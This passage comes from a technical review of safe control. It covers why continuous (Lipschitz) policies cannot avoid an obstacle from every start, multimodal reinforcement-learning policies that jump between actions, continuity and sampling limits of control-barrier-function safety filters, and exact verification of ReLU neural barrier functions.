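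Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues study a problem even closer to the steering example in their 2006 paper *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*. They divide the starts into those from which a vehicle passes above an obstacle and those from which it passes below, and point out that from some starts only one choice is safe. They prove that near the border between the two groups, arbitrarily small measurement noise can make even a discontinuous memoryless policy fail. As a remedy, they propose hysteresis, in which the controller remembers its choice and reverses it only for a clear reason.

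By March 2024, when Zou and colleagues posted their paper, other researchers already treated the obstruction as background knowledge. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (2024), from the same month, mentions in its review of earlier methods that continuous time-invariant vector fields give almost-global convergence at best. Murillo-González and Poveda, who use machine learning in robotics, cite the obstruction in *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* as their reason for combining learned perception with a controller that switches between two feedback laws.

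Zou and colleagues do not cite the work on navigation functions or hybrid control. Their contribution is to bring the obstruction into safe reinforcement learning, with a fixed deadline and a theorem about optimal trajectories, and to propose a learning algorithm that accounts for it.

### How many starts collide

A robot that follows a navigation function fails only from a set of starting points with zero area, because it has unlimited time. If it starts close to the curve that leads to the saddle, it moves away from the curve slowly at first but eventually escapes. With a deadline, robots that start close enough to the curve also fail. For a Lipschitz policy in the steering example, we can calculate how many starts this affects.

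Let L be the policy's Lipschitz constant, T the time to the wall and w half the wall's width. If two vehicles are a sideways distance d apart, their actions differ by at most L·d, so d grows at a rate of at most L·d. By time T it has grown by a factor of at most exp(LT). Two vehicles that arrive exactly at opposite edges of the wall end 2w apart, so they started at least 2w·exp(−LT) apart. Every vehicle that starts between them hits the wall, because trajectories with a Lipschitz policy cannot cross. In the steering example, where w = 0.5 and T = 1, the colliding starts have a total width of at least exp(−L), or about 0.0067 for L = 5.

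For a particular policy, we can find the exact width. Let u = Ly, limited to the range from −1 to 1, with L at least 2. This steep ramp replaces the jump at y = 0 in the earlier discontinuous rule. A vehicle that starts slightly to the left, at y₀, follows y = y₀·exp(Lt) until it reaches y = 1/L. This takes (1/L)·ln(1/(Ly₀)) units of time, and from then on the vehicle moves left at full speed. It arrives below 0.5 if it reaches full speed later than time 1/2 + 1/L. By symmetry, the colliding starts on both sides are those with

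|y₀| < (1/L)·exp(−(L/2 + 1)).

No policy with the same Lipschitz constant does better. Since the sideways speed is at most 1, the gap between two vehicles grows at a rate of at most 2, and also at most L times the gap. If we trace the gap backwards from 1 at the wall, it shrinks at a rate of at most 2 until it reaches 2/L, and then at most exponentially at rate L. At the start it is at least (2/L)·exp(−(L/2 + 1)), which is the width for the ramp.

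| L | Starts that collide lie within this distance of y = 0 | Share of starts that collide | Chance that 1,000 random runs include a collision | Random runs for a 95% chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0060 | 1 in 166 | 99.8% | 500 |
| 10 | 0.00025 | 1 in 4,000 | 22% | 12,000 |
| 20 | 0.0000008 | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.08% | 3.6 million |

These figures assume starts chosen uniformly between −1 and 1. With L = 10, an engineer who runs a thousand random tests has a 78% chance of seeing no collision, even though the policy cannot be safe.

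A search that uses the proof finds the collision much faster. The two outermost starts pass the wall on opposite sides, unless one of them collides. The engineer runs the start halfway between them. If it passes the wall, it replaces the outer start that passed on the same side. Each step halves the interval between the two starts, but the interval always contains all the colliding starts, so it cannot become narrower than the range they span. The search therefore finds a collision by the 12th midpoint for any policy with L = 10, and by the 21st for L = 20. In a system with more state variables, the same search works along any path of starts from one that passes on the left to one that passes on the right.

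Training is also harder when collisions are rare. Safe reinforcement learning algorithms often learn a feasibility function, which estimates the states from which the policy can stay safe. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error of this estimate that grows as the proportion of samples with violations falls. A safer policy therefore produces worse data about what remains unsafe. The paper's algorithm trains an additional policy to produce violations while staying close to the original one. In the steering example with L = 10, such a policy could supply the collisions that otherwise occur in only one random run in 4,000.

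If a policy is steep enough, the colliding starts stop mattering in practice. For the earlier ramp with L = 2,000, they lie within about 10⁻⁴³⁸ of the centre, a distance too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent as a positive number. The statement "safe from every start" is still false, and a grid-based check is impractical for a policy this steep.

### Learning a policy that jumps

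Zou and colleagues propose multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), an algorithm that can learn a real jump instead of a steep but continuous change. The policy is a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. Its network outputs their means as two candidate actions, with a probability for each, and the policy takes the more probable candidate. MUPO limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which discourages each candidate from changing steeply. The action jumps only where the other candidate becomes more probable.

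This works only if training preserves both candidates. MUPO trains the policy to match a target distribution that gives high probability to actions with high estimated reward. Many algorithms measure the mismatch by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tends to make a policy settle on one good action and ignore the others. MUPO adds the forward KL divergence, which penalises a policy for missing any good action, and reduces its weight from 1 to 0 during training. MUPO also discourages constraint violations by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward.

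In the steering example, the candidates could be u = 1 and u = −1. The network would not have to switch between them at a precise point, because a switch anywhere between y = −0.5 and y = 0.5 gets every vehicle past the wall. Zou and colleagues argue that training converges to a safe policy if the penalty is large enough, but they prove only that a continuous policy would fail, not that any particular trained network is safe.

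MUPO was tested on two simulated driving tasks against two algorithms that learn continuous policies, soft actor-critic (SAC) and its distributional variant (DSAC). In the Bypass task, a car has to steer round a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the Encounter task, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car has to either speed up and pass in front of it or slow down and let it go first. The safe choices in this task differ in timing instead of direction, but averaging them can still cause a collision.

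In tests from a limited number of random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards, both higher than SAC, and all the policies appeared to satisfy the constraints. The difference showed when Zou and colleagues plotted the action against the starting position. In the Bypass task, all the policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre, the continuous policies steered almost straight ahead, while MUPO's action jumped from one side to the other. The Encounter task showed the same pattern in acceleration and braking.

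Zou and colleagues then ran the Bypass task from three starts, at −0.01, 0 and +0.01 metres from the centre of the road. MUPO's behaviour changed abruptly between these starts, while DSAC's changed gradually and violated the constraint. They report that the starts that led to violations covered less than a centimetre, and suggest that this is why earlier studies had missed the problem. The distance is of a similar order of magnitude in the steering example, where, if one unit is a metre, a ramp with L = 5 collides from starts within 6 millimetres of the centre.

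Zou and colleagues also tested both kinds of policy on a real mobile robot, which drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle in the middle of its path. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With the policy that jumps, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

These experiments show that the predicted failure happens in practice, but not how often. Zou and colleagues do not report the number of robot runs, the fraction that ended in a collision, or the exact width of the colliding region in simulation. They also do not give the Lipschitz constants of the trained DSAC and SAC policies, so nobody can compare that width with the theoretical minimum. Three starts around a known danger point are enough to demonstrate a collision under DSAC, but not to establish that MUPO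 is safe from every start.

### What a small Lipschitz constant costs

Engineers have good reasons to keep a policy's Lipschitz constant small. Policies from reinforcement learning often respond to tiny changes in the state with large changes in the action, and the resulting oscillations wear out motors and bearings. Some training methods therefore penalize the policy for taking very different actions in similar states. In the steering example, such a penalty discourages the steep change in action that the policy needs near y = 0. Reducing L from 20 to 10 multiplies the collision rate by about 300, and reducing it from 10 to 5 multiplies it by another 24.

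Kwak and Hwang (2026) acknowledge this conflict in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, noting that a single Lipschitz limit for the whole state space can keep a policy from reaching the optimal solution because different regions need different limits. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if the system could have reached either from the same previous state.

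Kwak and Hwang tested ASAP on standard simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper trained with the common algorithm PPO. ASAP reduced the hopper's oscillation score from 1.709 to 0.179, but its average reward also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. They attribute this drop to excessive smoothing where the action has to change quickly. With two older smoothing methods, the reward fell to 2,362 and 2,345. The standard deviations were around 1,000, so the hopper results alone are weak evidence that smoothing lowers reward. On a two-legged walker, ASAP increased the reward from 2,654 to 3,128. In any case, a collision that happens once in 4,000 runs would barely change the average reward.

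A smooth policy can fail even without an obstacle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes a system in which a policy has to correct a small error without knowing which of two actions reduces it. If the policy is smooth and has slope k where the error is near zero, each step multiplies the error by either ρ + k or ρ − k, where ρ is a property of the system. At least one of these factors exceeds 1 whatever the slope, and when that factor applies, the error grows exponentially. A policy can avoid this by giving up smoothness, using a richer form of randomness, or remembering earlier states.

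A Lipschitz policy can nevertheless perform almost as well on average as a discontinuous one. In *Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions*, Bokanowski, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026) study networks that approximate the best policy for a system that moves in discrete time steps. The best policy may be bang-bang, meaning it switches between extreme actions, like the discontinuous rule that gets every vehicle past the wall. They prove that for any ε > 0, some Lipschitz policy has an expected cost within ε of the best possible.

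This result also has regularity assumptions. The set of available actions must be convex, because the proof smooths the policy by averaging actions. If the vehicle could steer only hard left or hard right, its only continuous policies would be "always left" and "always right", and neither would approximate the switching rule. The cost must also be Lipschitz, which excludes a cost of 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise. A cost that measures how far inside the wall's edge the vehicle arrives is Lipschitz.

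The theorem does not specify how large L has to be for a given ε, and Bokanowski and colleagues warn that it may grow without limit as ε shrinks. Their error estimate also contains a factor that may grow exponentially with L. They therefore prove that suitably chosen and trained networks converge to the best expected cost, but do not establish how large a network has to be for a given accuracy. Applying the estimate directly to a bang-bang policy does not help, because any continuous policy differs from it by at least 1, or by an amount arbitrarily close to 1, at some states near the jump from −1 to 1.

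In the steering example, we can calculate the expected cost exactly. Suppose the cost is the distance from the point of impact to the nearer edge of the wall, or zero if the vehicle misses it. For the clipped ramp, the average over all starts is

(1/L²)·(exp(−(L/2 + 1)) − exp(−L)/2),

which is about 0.0011 for L = 5, 0.000025 for L = 10 and 0.00000004 for L = 20. A moderate Lipschitz constant is therefore enough to make the average cost tiny. The vehicle that starts at y = 0 still hits the middle of the wall, at a cost of 0.5, however large L is.

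## Continuity and convexity in control-barrier safety filters

A safety filter checks every action before the vehicle carries it out, but it may not prevent the collisions that a continuous policy causes in the steering example. The filter and the learned policy together form another policy, and the standard safety proof assumes that this combined policy is Lipschitz. Whether that assumption holds depends on the shape of the safe-action set and on how the set changes from state to state.

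Most CBF filters are for control-affine systems, whose velocity is a drift f(x) plus a term proportional to the action:

x' = f(x) + G(x)u.

The rate of change of the barrier h then has the same form, so the CBF condition h' ≥ −α(h) becomes

a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ 0, with a(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + α(h(x)) and b(x) = ∇h(x)G(x),

where ∇h is the gradient of h. The number a(x) is the margin when the action is zero, and b(x) measures how strongly each component of the action affects h.

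Let k(x) be the action that the learned policy proposes. The filter outputs the action u that minimises |u − k(x)|² subject to this inequality. Such a problem, with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, is a quadratic program (QP). With a single constraint and no limits on the action, it has an explicit solution. If k satisfies the inequality, the filter outputs k. Otherwise it outputs

u = k − b·(a + b·k)/|b|²,

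which moves the action in the direction of b just far enough to satisfy the inequality.

Suppose a robot drives towards a barrier at speed u, so that its distance d from the barrier obeys d' = −u. With h = d and α(h) = h, the inequality is u ≤ d. When the robot is two metres from the barrier, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 metres per second to 2 and leaves a proposed speed of 1 unchanged.

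Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this approach with Lipschitz policies in mind. An earlier method, invariance control, intervened only at the boundary of the safe set, so its action was discontinuous and could chatter (switch rapidly back and forth). Later work keeps the Lipschitz assumption, including *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023), where the barrier function h is a neural network.

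### What convexity contributes

If b(x) is not zero, the actions that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, which for a two-dimensional action is everything on one side of a straight line. A half-space is convex, so the average of two safe actions is also safe. Limits such as −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 preserve convexity, because the overlap of two convex sets is convex. Without control-affine dynamics, convexity can fail. If the action is a heading angle and an obstacle lies straight ahead, the safe angles may be those at least 30 degrees to the left or right.

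Convexity keeps the filter from magnifying changes in the proposed action. Projection onto the nearest point of a fixed convex set has Lipschitz constant 1, so a change of 0.1 in the proposal changes the output by at most 0.1. But if the safe actions are those with u ≤ −0.5 or u ≥ 0.5, the set is not convex, and the nearest safe action jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as the proposal passes zero.

The safe-action set also changes with the state, and two classical theorems show when a continuous selection still exists. Zvi Artstein's 1983 theorem uses the averaging argument from the discussion of strict CBFs, which yields a smooth policy if every state has an action that satisfies the condition with some margin. Ernest Michael's 1956 selection theorem needs no margin, but it requires the safe-action set to be non-empty, closed and convex at every state, and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity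 means that every safe action at a state has safe actions close to it at all nearby states, so the set can suddenly gain actions as the state moves away but not suddenly lose them.

Neither theorem implies that the filter is continuous. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the filter is continuous if the proposal is continuous and every state in the safe set has an action with h' > −α(h). The strict inequality makes the safe-action set lower semicontinuous, and the nearest safe action then varies continuously.

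The strict inequality also lets the filter satisfy the CBF condition slightly outside the safe set. As with a CBF on a neighbourhood of the set, h must then increase there, so trajectories cannot leave the set, since leaving would require h to decrease. This argument needs only a continuous closed loop, not a Lipschitz one. The system x' = √|x| can leave the set x ≤ 0 despite passing Nagumo's test, but it is not a counterexample. With h = −x, h decreases at the rate √x outside the set, which violates the CBF condition.

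In the steering example, the safe-action map has no continuous selection. Only u = 1 is safe on the upper edge of the triangle of doomed states and only u = −1 on the lower edge, so a continuous safe policy would have to equal both 1 and −1 at the tip, where the edges meet. Michael's theorem does not apply because the set of safe actions at the tip, {−1, 1}, is not convex. The map is also not lower semicontinuous there, since u = 1 is safe at the tip but no action close to 1 is safe on the lower edge.

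A continuous policy can be safe even when the safe-action set is in two pieces. For example, if steering hard left is safe at every state, the policy can always do that. The difficulty arises when each piece disappears at some states and the policy has to cross the gap between them.

### Where a filter can jump

When the filter has one constraint, its formula divides by |b|², so problems can arise only near states where b is zero. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) therefore assume that b is non-zero at every state in the safe set, a property called relative degree one. They prove that the filter is then locally Lipschitz.

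This assumption can hold for some unbounded safe sets. If a car must stay at least two seconds behind the car in front, h can be the distance minus twice the speed, and braking affects h equally at every state. But when the safe set is closed and bounded, h has a maximum inside it, because h is zero on the boundary and positive in the interior. At the maximum the gradient of h is zero, and so is b. Alyaseen and colleagues point out that relative degree one therefore cannot hold throughout such a set, so the theorem never applies to it.

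The maximum of h is not a problem, because α(h) is positive there and every action satisfies the inequality. Alyaseen and colleagues instead assume only that the drift makes h rise at boundary states where the action has no effect on h. Under this assumption, the filter cannot jump. If the assumption fails and α is suitably chosen, the filter can jump only at boundary states where ∇h·f and ∇h·G are both zero. These states depend only on the safe set, so choosing a different h or α for the same set does not remove them.

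Alyaseen and colleagues call a CBF strong if its inequality can also hold on an open region around the safe set, and weak otherwise. A strong CBF gives a continuous filter, while a weak one always has at least one boundary state where the filter may jump. Ong and colleagues avoid the Lipschitz assumption by using a condition outside the safe set, but weak CBFs don't meet that condition. For weak CBFs, the proof therefore still needs a Lipschitz filter, although the filter may not be continuous.

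Their example of a bounded jump is the double integrator, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = u, where x₁ is the position, x₂ the velocity and u the acceleration. The safe set is the unit disc, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and α(h) = h. For positive velocities, the inequality is

u ≤ −x₁ + h/(2x₂).

Suppose the proposed action is zero. On the boundary just above (1, 0), the filter outputs an acceleration close to −1. At (1, 0), the velocity is zero, so no action affects h, and the filter outputs zero. The CBF is weak because h is negative just to the right, for example at (1.01, 0), and no action can increase h there.

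A smooth safe policy still exists for this set. Under u = −x₁, the state moves in a circle around the origin and h stays constant, so the CBF condition holds throughout the disc. The filter's output jumps only because the filter always makes the smallest correction.

The designer can also change the safe set. The tilted ellipse x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 0.5 lies inside the disc. At its rightmost point, where the action again has no effect on h, the velocity is negative, so the drift moves the state inside. By symmetry, the same is true at the leftmost point, where the velocity is positive. The ellipse therefore has a strong CBF and a filter without jumps.

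The jump is unbounded in the system from the introduction where x₂' = x₂²u. In both this system and the double integrator, the size of the correction is the shortfall in the inequality divided by the action's effect on h, and both quantities approach zero near (1, 0). They shrink at the same rate along the boundary in the double integrator, but in the other system the action's effect shrinks as x₂³, much faster than the shortfall. Alyaseen and colleagues derive a test that compares these rates using first derivatives at the suspect state. When the proposal is zero, the filter picks the smallest action that satisfies the CBF condition at each state, so if its output is unbounded, no bounded policy can satisfy the condition.

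### Several constraints at once

A drone may have to avoid two obstacles and stay within radio range. Each requirement adds an inequality that defines a half-space of actions, and the safe-action set is the overlap of these half-spaces. The set is still convex, but its corners can move very quickly as the state changes.

*Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) collects the conditions, called constraint qualifications, under which the solution of such a program is regular. Slater's condition requires an action that satisfies every inequality strictly. Linear independence requires that, among the inequalities that hold with equality at the solution, no b vector be a linear combination of the others. The table gives the main results for a QP that has a solution at every state and whose coefficients vary smoothly with the state.

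| Additional condition | Regularity of the filter | Trajectories of the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear independence | Locally Lipschitz | Exist and are unique |
| Slater's condition, one-dimensional action | Locally Lipschitz | Exist and are unique |
| Slater's condition, several action components | Continuous, but may not be locally Lipschitz | Exist, but may not be unique |
| Around each state, safe actions stay within a common bound | Bounded nearby, but may jump | Exist in Filippov's sense |
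| None | May jump or grow without limit | May not exist |

In the fourth row, the condition is that every nearby state has at least one safe action within the bound.

The difference between the second and third rows goes back to a counterexample that Stephen Robinson published in 1982. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give a version with two action components. The program finds the smallest action that satisfies

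u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂.

Slater's condition holds at every state, because the action (2 + |x₂|, 0) satisfies both inequalities strictly. For small positive s, the solution is (1, 0) at the state (s, 0) and (1, s/2) at (s, s²/2). The actions differ by s/2 and the states by s²/2, a ratio of 1/s, which is 100 when s = 0.01. The ratio grows without bound as s approaches zero, so the solution is not Lipschitz near the origin. As x₁ approaches zero, the boundary lines of the two half-spaces become parallel, and a tiny shift in one line moves their intersection a long way. Robinson's original example has four action components and the same ratio.

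Without Slater's condition, the filter's output can jump. In another example from Agrawal and colleagues, the state is a single number x, the proposed action is (−2, 0), and the inequalities are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + xu₂ ≥ 1 + x. As x increases past zero, the output jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 1), even though every coefficient varies smoothly with x. Slater's condition fails at x = 0 because the inequalities permit only actions with u₁ = 1, so no action satisfies both strictly.

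Agrawal and colleagues note that constraint qualifications are generally difficult to verify. Some designers assume the regularity they need. For instance, *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) requires regular constraints to obtain a Lipschitz filter without chattering, and describes its regularity assumption as mild.

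### Two repairs and what they cost

Agrawal and colleagues avoid constraint qualifications by starting from a Lipschitz policy that is known to be safe. At each state, they measure the distance from this policy's action to the nearest constraint. Their filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one within a ball of that radius around the safe action. The ball lies inside the safe-action set, and its centre and radius vary in a Lipschitz way, so the filter's output is also Lipschitz. The filter's optimization problem is a second-order cone program with an explicit solution.

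The ball can be much smaller than the safe-action set, so the filter may change the proposal more than necessary. In the example with the jump, the ball shrinks to a single point at x = 0, and the filter outputs (1, 1) regardless of the proposal. The designer must also start with a Lipschitz safe policy. Agrawal and colleagues suggest constructing one from a central point of each safe-action set. One construction needs Slater's condition, and the other needs the whole set to vary in a Lipschitz way. Neither can work in the steering example, because no Lipschitz policy is safe from every starting state.

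In *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) make the action part of the state. In the simplest version, the QP chooses an auxiliary input ν, and the applied action u follows it according to u' = (ν − u)/τ, where τ is a time constant. Additional inequalities preserve the original safety condition, keep u within its limits and bound how fast u changes.

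As a result, u is Lipschitz in time, so the action cannot jump along a trajectory. This differs from a Lipschitz policy, which assigns similar actions to nearby states. The method adds at least one state variable for each action component and assumes that all the inequalities always have a common solution. Its theorems also assume that ν is Lipschitz. Since ν is now the output of a QP, as u was before, this only moves the regularity assumption from u to ν.

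In the simulation, a vehicle starts at distance 3 from the centre of a circular obstacle of radius 1, heading 15 degrees to one side of the centre. The vehicle passes the obstacle more smoothly with the new filter than with an ordinary one. With a third filter, which penalises changes in the action, the vehicle reaches a state where the filter's QP has no solution.

Liu and colleagues also describe a simpler model in which the speed is constant and the only action is the turn rate. When this vehicle points straight at the centre, the turn rate drops out of the CBF inequality. With the same gains and a speed of 2, the starting speed in their simulation, no turn rate satisfies the inequality once the vehicle is within about 1.44 of the centre.

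### Why the steering example has no differentiable barrier

The same thing happens in the steering example, whichever differentiable barrier the designer chooses. Suppose h is a CBF whose safe set contains every starting point and excludes the wall. The unsafe set, where h < 0, then includes the wall and perhaps a region in front of it. This set cannot extend sideways beyond the vehicle's reach, because a vehicle starting at y = 1 must pass it on the left and one starting at y = −1 must pass it on the right. The set therefore has a point closest to the starting line.

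At that point, h is zero and its boundary runs straight across the vehicle's path, so ∂h/∂y = 0. The definition of a CBF requires a non-zero gradient on the boundary, and h falls as the vehicle enters the region, so ∂h/∂x is negative. Since x' = 1 and y' = u,

h' = ∂h/∂x + u·∂h/∂y = ∂h/∂x < 0

for every u. But the CBF condition requires h' ≥ 0 on the boundary, so no differentiable CBF exists. The theorem that any Lipschitz policy satisfying the CBF condition is safe is vacuous here.

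This argument does not apply to the largest possible safe set, because that set's boundary has a corner at the triangle's tip, and the vehicle can leave the corner along either edge. The function |y| + 0.5 − x is non-negative exactly on this set, but it has no derivative with respect to y at y = 0.

If an engineer uses a smooth barrier anyway, the problem appears in the filter's output. For example, a circle of radius 0.7 around the middle of the wall gives h = (x − 1)² + y² − 0.49. With α(h) = 10h, when the vehicle reaches x = 0.3, the filter requires a sideways speed of about 70 to the left if y = 0.01 and about 70 to the right if y = −0.01, but the vehicle's limit is 1. At y = 0, the program has no solution from about x = 0.19 onwards, whatever the limit. The software then has to relax the safety condition or switch to another rule, and the CBF proof no longer applies.

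The designer can instead use two barriers, h₁ = y + 0.5 − x and h₂ = −y + 0.5 − x. The vehicle can still pass on the left if h₁ ≥ 0 and on the right if h₂ ≥ 0, and it is safe if at least one holds. The matrix CBFs of Ong and colleagues give a continuous filter for such either-or sets. Their condition limits how fast each barrier may fall, with looser limits for barriers below the highest one. All the limits apply to the same action, so the safe-action set is again an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex.

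The method restores convexity by requiring one action to satisfy both barrier conditions. At the tip of the triangle, both barriers are zero, so neither may decrease. Since h₁' = u − 1 and h₂' = −u − 1, u would have to be at least 1 and at most −1, which no action satisfies.

### Filters that leave a robot stuck

When a robot can stop, a continuous filter can keep it safe from every safe starting point, and the topological obstruction only affects whether it reaches its target. For example, suppose a robot moves in the plane with x' = u, its target is at the origin, and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The barrier function h is half the squared distance from the obstacle's centre, minus half the squared radius. Its gradient is non-zero everywhere outside the obstacle, so the filter is locally Lipschitz whenever the proposed control is Lipschitz, and the safety theorem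 applies.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) study this robot in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Their quadratic program combines the barrier with a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The controller tries to reduce V. For V = (6x₁² + x₂²)/2, they find that the robot can come to rest at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle from the target. Even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, ends up there.

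A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the proposal is the direction in which V falls fastest, (−6x₁, −x₂). At (0, 4.5) it points straight into the obstacle, and the filter cancels it completely. Elsewhere on this side of the obstacle's edge, the filter removes only the part that points into the obstacle, and the robot slides along the edge. At an angle φ from the top, it moves away from the top at speed

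sin φ · (3 − 7.5 cos φ).

This is negative for angles between 0 and 66 degrees, so the robot slides back to the top and stays there. With V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 instead, the speed is 3 sin φ. This is positive, so any robot not exactly at the top slides round the obstacle. The stopping point is stable when the curves of constant V bend more sharply there than the obstacle does.

The Poincaré–Hopf count for navigation functions also applies here. The target and the stable stopping point contribute 1 each, and the two saddles, at 66 degrees on either side of the top, contribute −1 each, for the required total of zero. With the circular V, the only stationary point besides the target is the unavoidable saddle, so the stable stopping point comes from the choice of V, not from topology.

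Unwanted equilibria can also occur where topology does not require them. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable ones can exist even in convex safe sets, for a large class of proposed policies and filter settings. These equilibria can form a continuum instead of isolated points. The filtered system can also circle forever or move off to infinity. A designer can find the equilibria before deployment by solving an algebraic equation that the paper derives. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) characterises where all equilibria can lie when a quadratic program combines a barrier with a Lyapunov function, and proposes a modified program.

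Reis and colleagues propose rotating V as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the gradients of V and h never align. The rotation angle is an additional state, so the controller has memory. They prove that this removes the equilibria on the obstacle's boundary. Every trajectory in their simulations reached the target, but their theorem does not guarantee this from every starting point.

### Between two updates

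The CBF proofs assume that the filter adjusts the action continuously. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, a computer solves the QP at intervals and holds the action constant in between. The CBF inequality then holds at each update but may fail before the next one.

For the robot driving towards a barrier, a filter with α(h) = γh permits a speed of up to γd at distance d. If the robot always drives at this speed and the filter acts continuously, the distance shrinks as exp(−γt) and never reaches zero, however large γ is. If the filter updates every Δ seconds, the distance changes from d to (1 − γΔ)d in one step. With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the distance halves. With γ = 15, which the continuous-time theorem also covers, a robot 1 metre from the barrier may drive at 15 metres per second and would be half a metre past the barrier at the next update.

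Adding a margin to the inequality can close this gap. Suppose that, while the action stays constant, a(x) + b(x)·u falls at a rate of at most M. If the filter requires a + b·u ≥ MΔ at each update, the original inequality holds until the next update. For the robot with γ = 15, this reduces the permitted speed at 1 metre from 15 to 6 metres per second, and the robot is 0.4 metres from the barrier at the next update.

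To calculate M, the designer needs bounds on how fast the system moves and on how fast a and b change with the state. These bounds are again regularity assumptions, but on the dynamics and the barrier rather than the policy. The policy may be discontinuous. The action is constant between updates, so Lipschitz dynamics give exactly one trajectory whether or not the filter is continuous.

No action provides a positive margin at the boundary states where a filter with a weak CBF may jump, because a and b are both zero there and a + b·u is therefore zero for every u. The double integrator has this problem at (1, 0) when the safe set is the unit disc. With the tilted ellipse, a is positive wherever b is zero, and a margin exists at every state if the updates are frequent enough.

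## Neural barrier functions: kinks and certificates that cannot exist

When a neural network b is the barrier function, the safe set consists of the states where b is zero or greater. Many of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. At zero it has a kink, where it is continuous but its slope is undefined.

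A ReLU network divides the state space into regions. Within each region, the same neurons are active (have positive inputs) and the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its gradient is constant. Where two regions meet, the gradient usually jumps, and the network has a kink. The network is still Lipschitz continuous, but the CBF condition limits how fast b may fall, and the usual proof calculates that rate from the gradient, which does not exist at the kinks.

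Checking the condition only where the gradient exists can be unsound, even though the kinks fill no area or volume and a randomly chosen state almost never lies on one. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example.

### A diamond with two leaking corners

The system in their example is

x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂,

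and the action u can be arbitrarily large. The state has to stay within a distance of 3 from the origin. The candidate barrier is b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which is non-negative on a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). A network with four ReLU neurons represents b exactly, because |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁).

Wherever b has a gradient, its slope in the x₁ direction is 1 or −1, so the action always affects b. With no limit on u, every boundary state where b has a gradient has some action that keeps b from falling, so the check passes.

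Near the top corner, (0, 1), the required actions conflict. To the right of the corner, b' = −u − 5x₂, so u must be at most about −5. To the left, b' = u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, so u must be at least about 5. These actions push the state from both sides onto the line x₁ = 0, where the kink lies. On this line, x₂' = 5x₂ whatever the action, so the state slides upwards and out through the corner. Starting from (0, 0.3), it reaches the corner in 0.24 units of time.

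No policy can prevent the escape. Inside the diamond |x₁| is at most 1, so x₂ rises whenever it is above 1/5. A state with x₂ = 0.3 leaves within 0.42 units of time under any policy. The same happens at the bottom corner, and the states with |x₂| > 1/5 make up 64% of the diamond's area.

Other kinks are harmless. At the right-hand corner, (1, 0), the region above requires u ≤ 0 and the region below requires u ≤ −2, so u = −2 satisfies both.

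### Checking the corners as well

Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient with a tangent cone, the set of velocities that, to first order, keep the state in the safe set. At a kink, their condition requires an action that keeps the state in one of the adjoining regions without lowering b there. At the top corner of the diamond, staying in the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, but keeping b from falling there requires u ≤ −5. For the left-hand region, the requirements are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No action satisfies either pair, so the diamond correctly fails the condition.

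To check a trained network, their program divides the state space into boxes and finds the boxes where b may be zero. It lists the regions that cross the boundary in these boxes, then solves an optimisation problem for each region and for each place where regions meet. In one benchmark, an aircraft with three state variables has to avoid a tree trunk. The check took 3 minutes for a barrier network with one layer of 128 neurons and 3.3 hours for one with two layers of 64. Two general-purpose solvers, dReal and Z3, did not finish checking either network within six hours.

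The check does not depend on a particular policy, which avoids some false alarms. When dReal checked one of the aircraft networks together with the controller from training, it found a state where that controller made b fall at a rate of 1.30, although b would have risen slightly with u = 0. However, the benchmark is easier than the steering example. The training controller first turns the aircraft in the same direction from every starting state, so the test does not require a choice between left and right.

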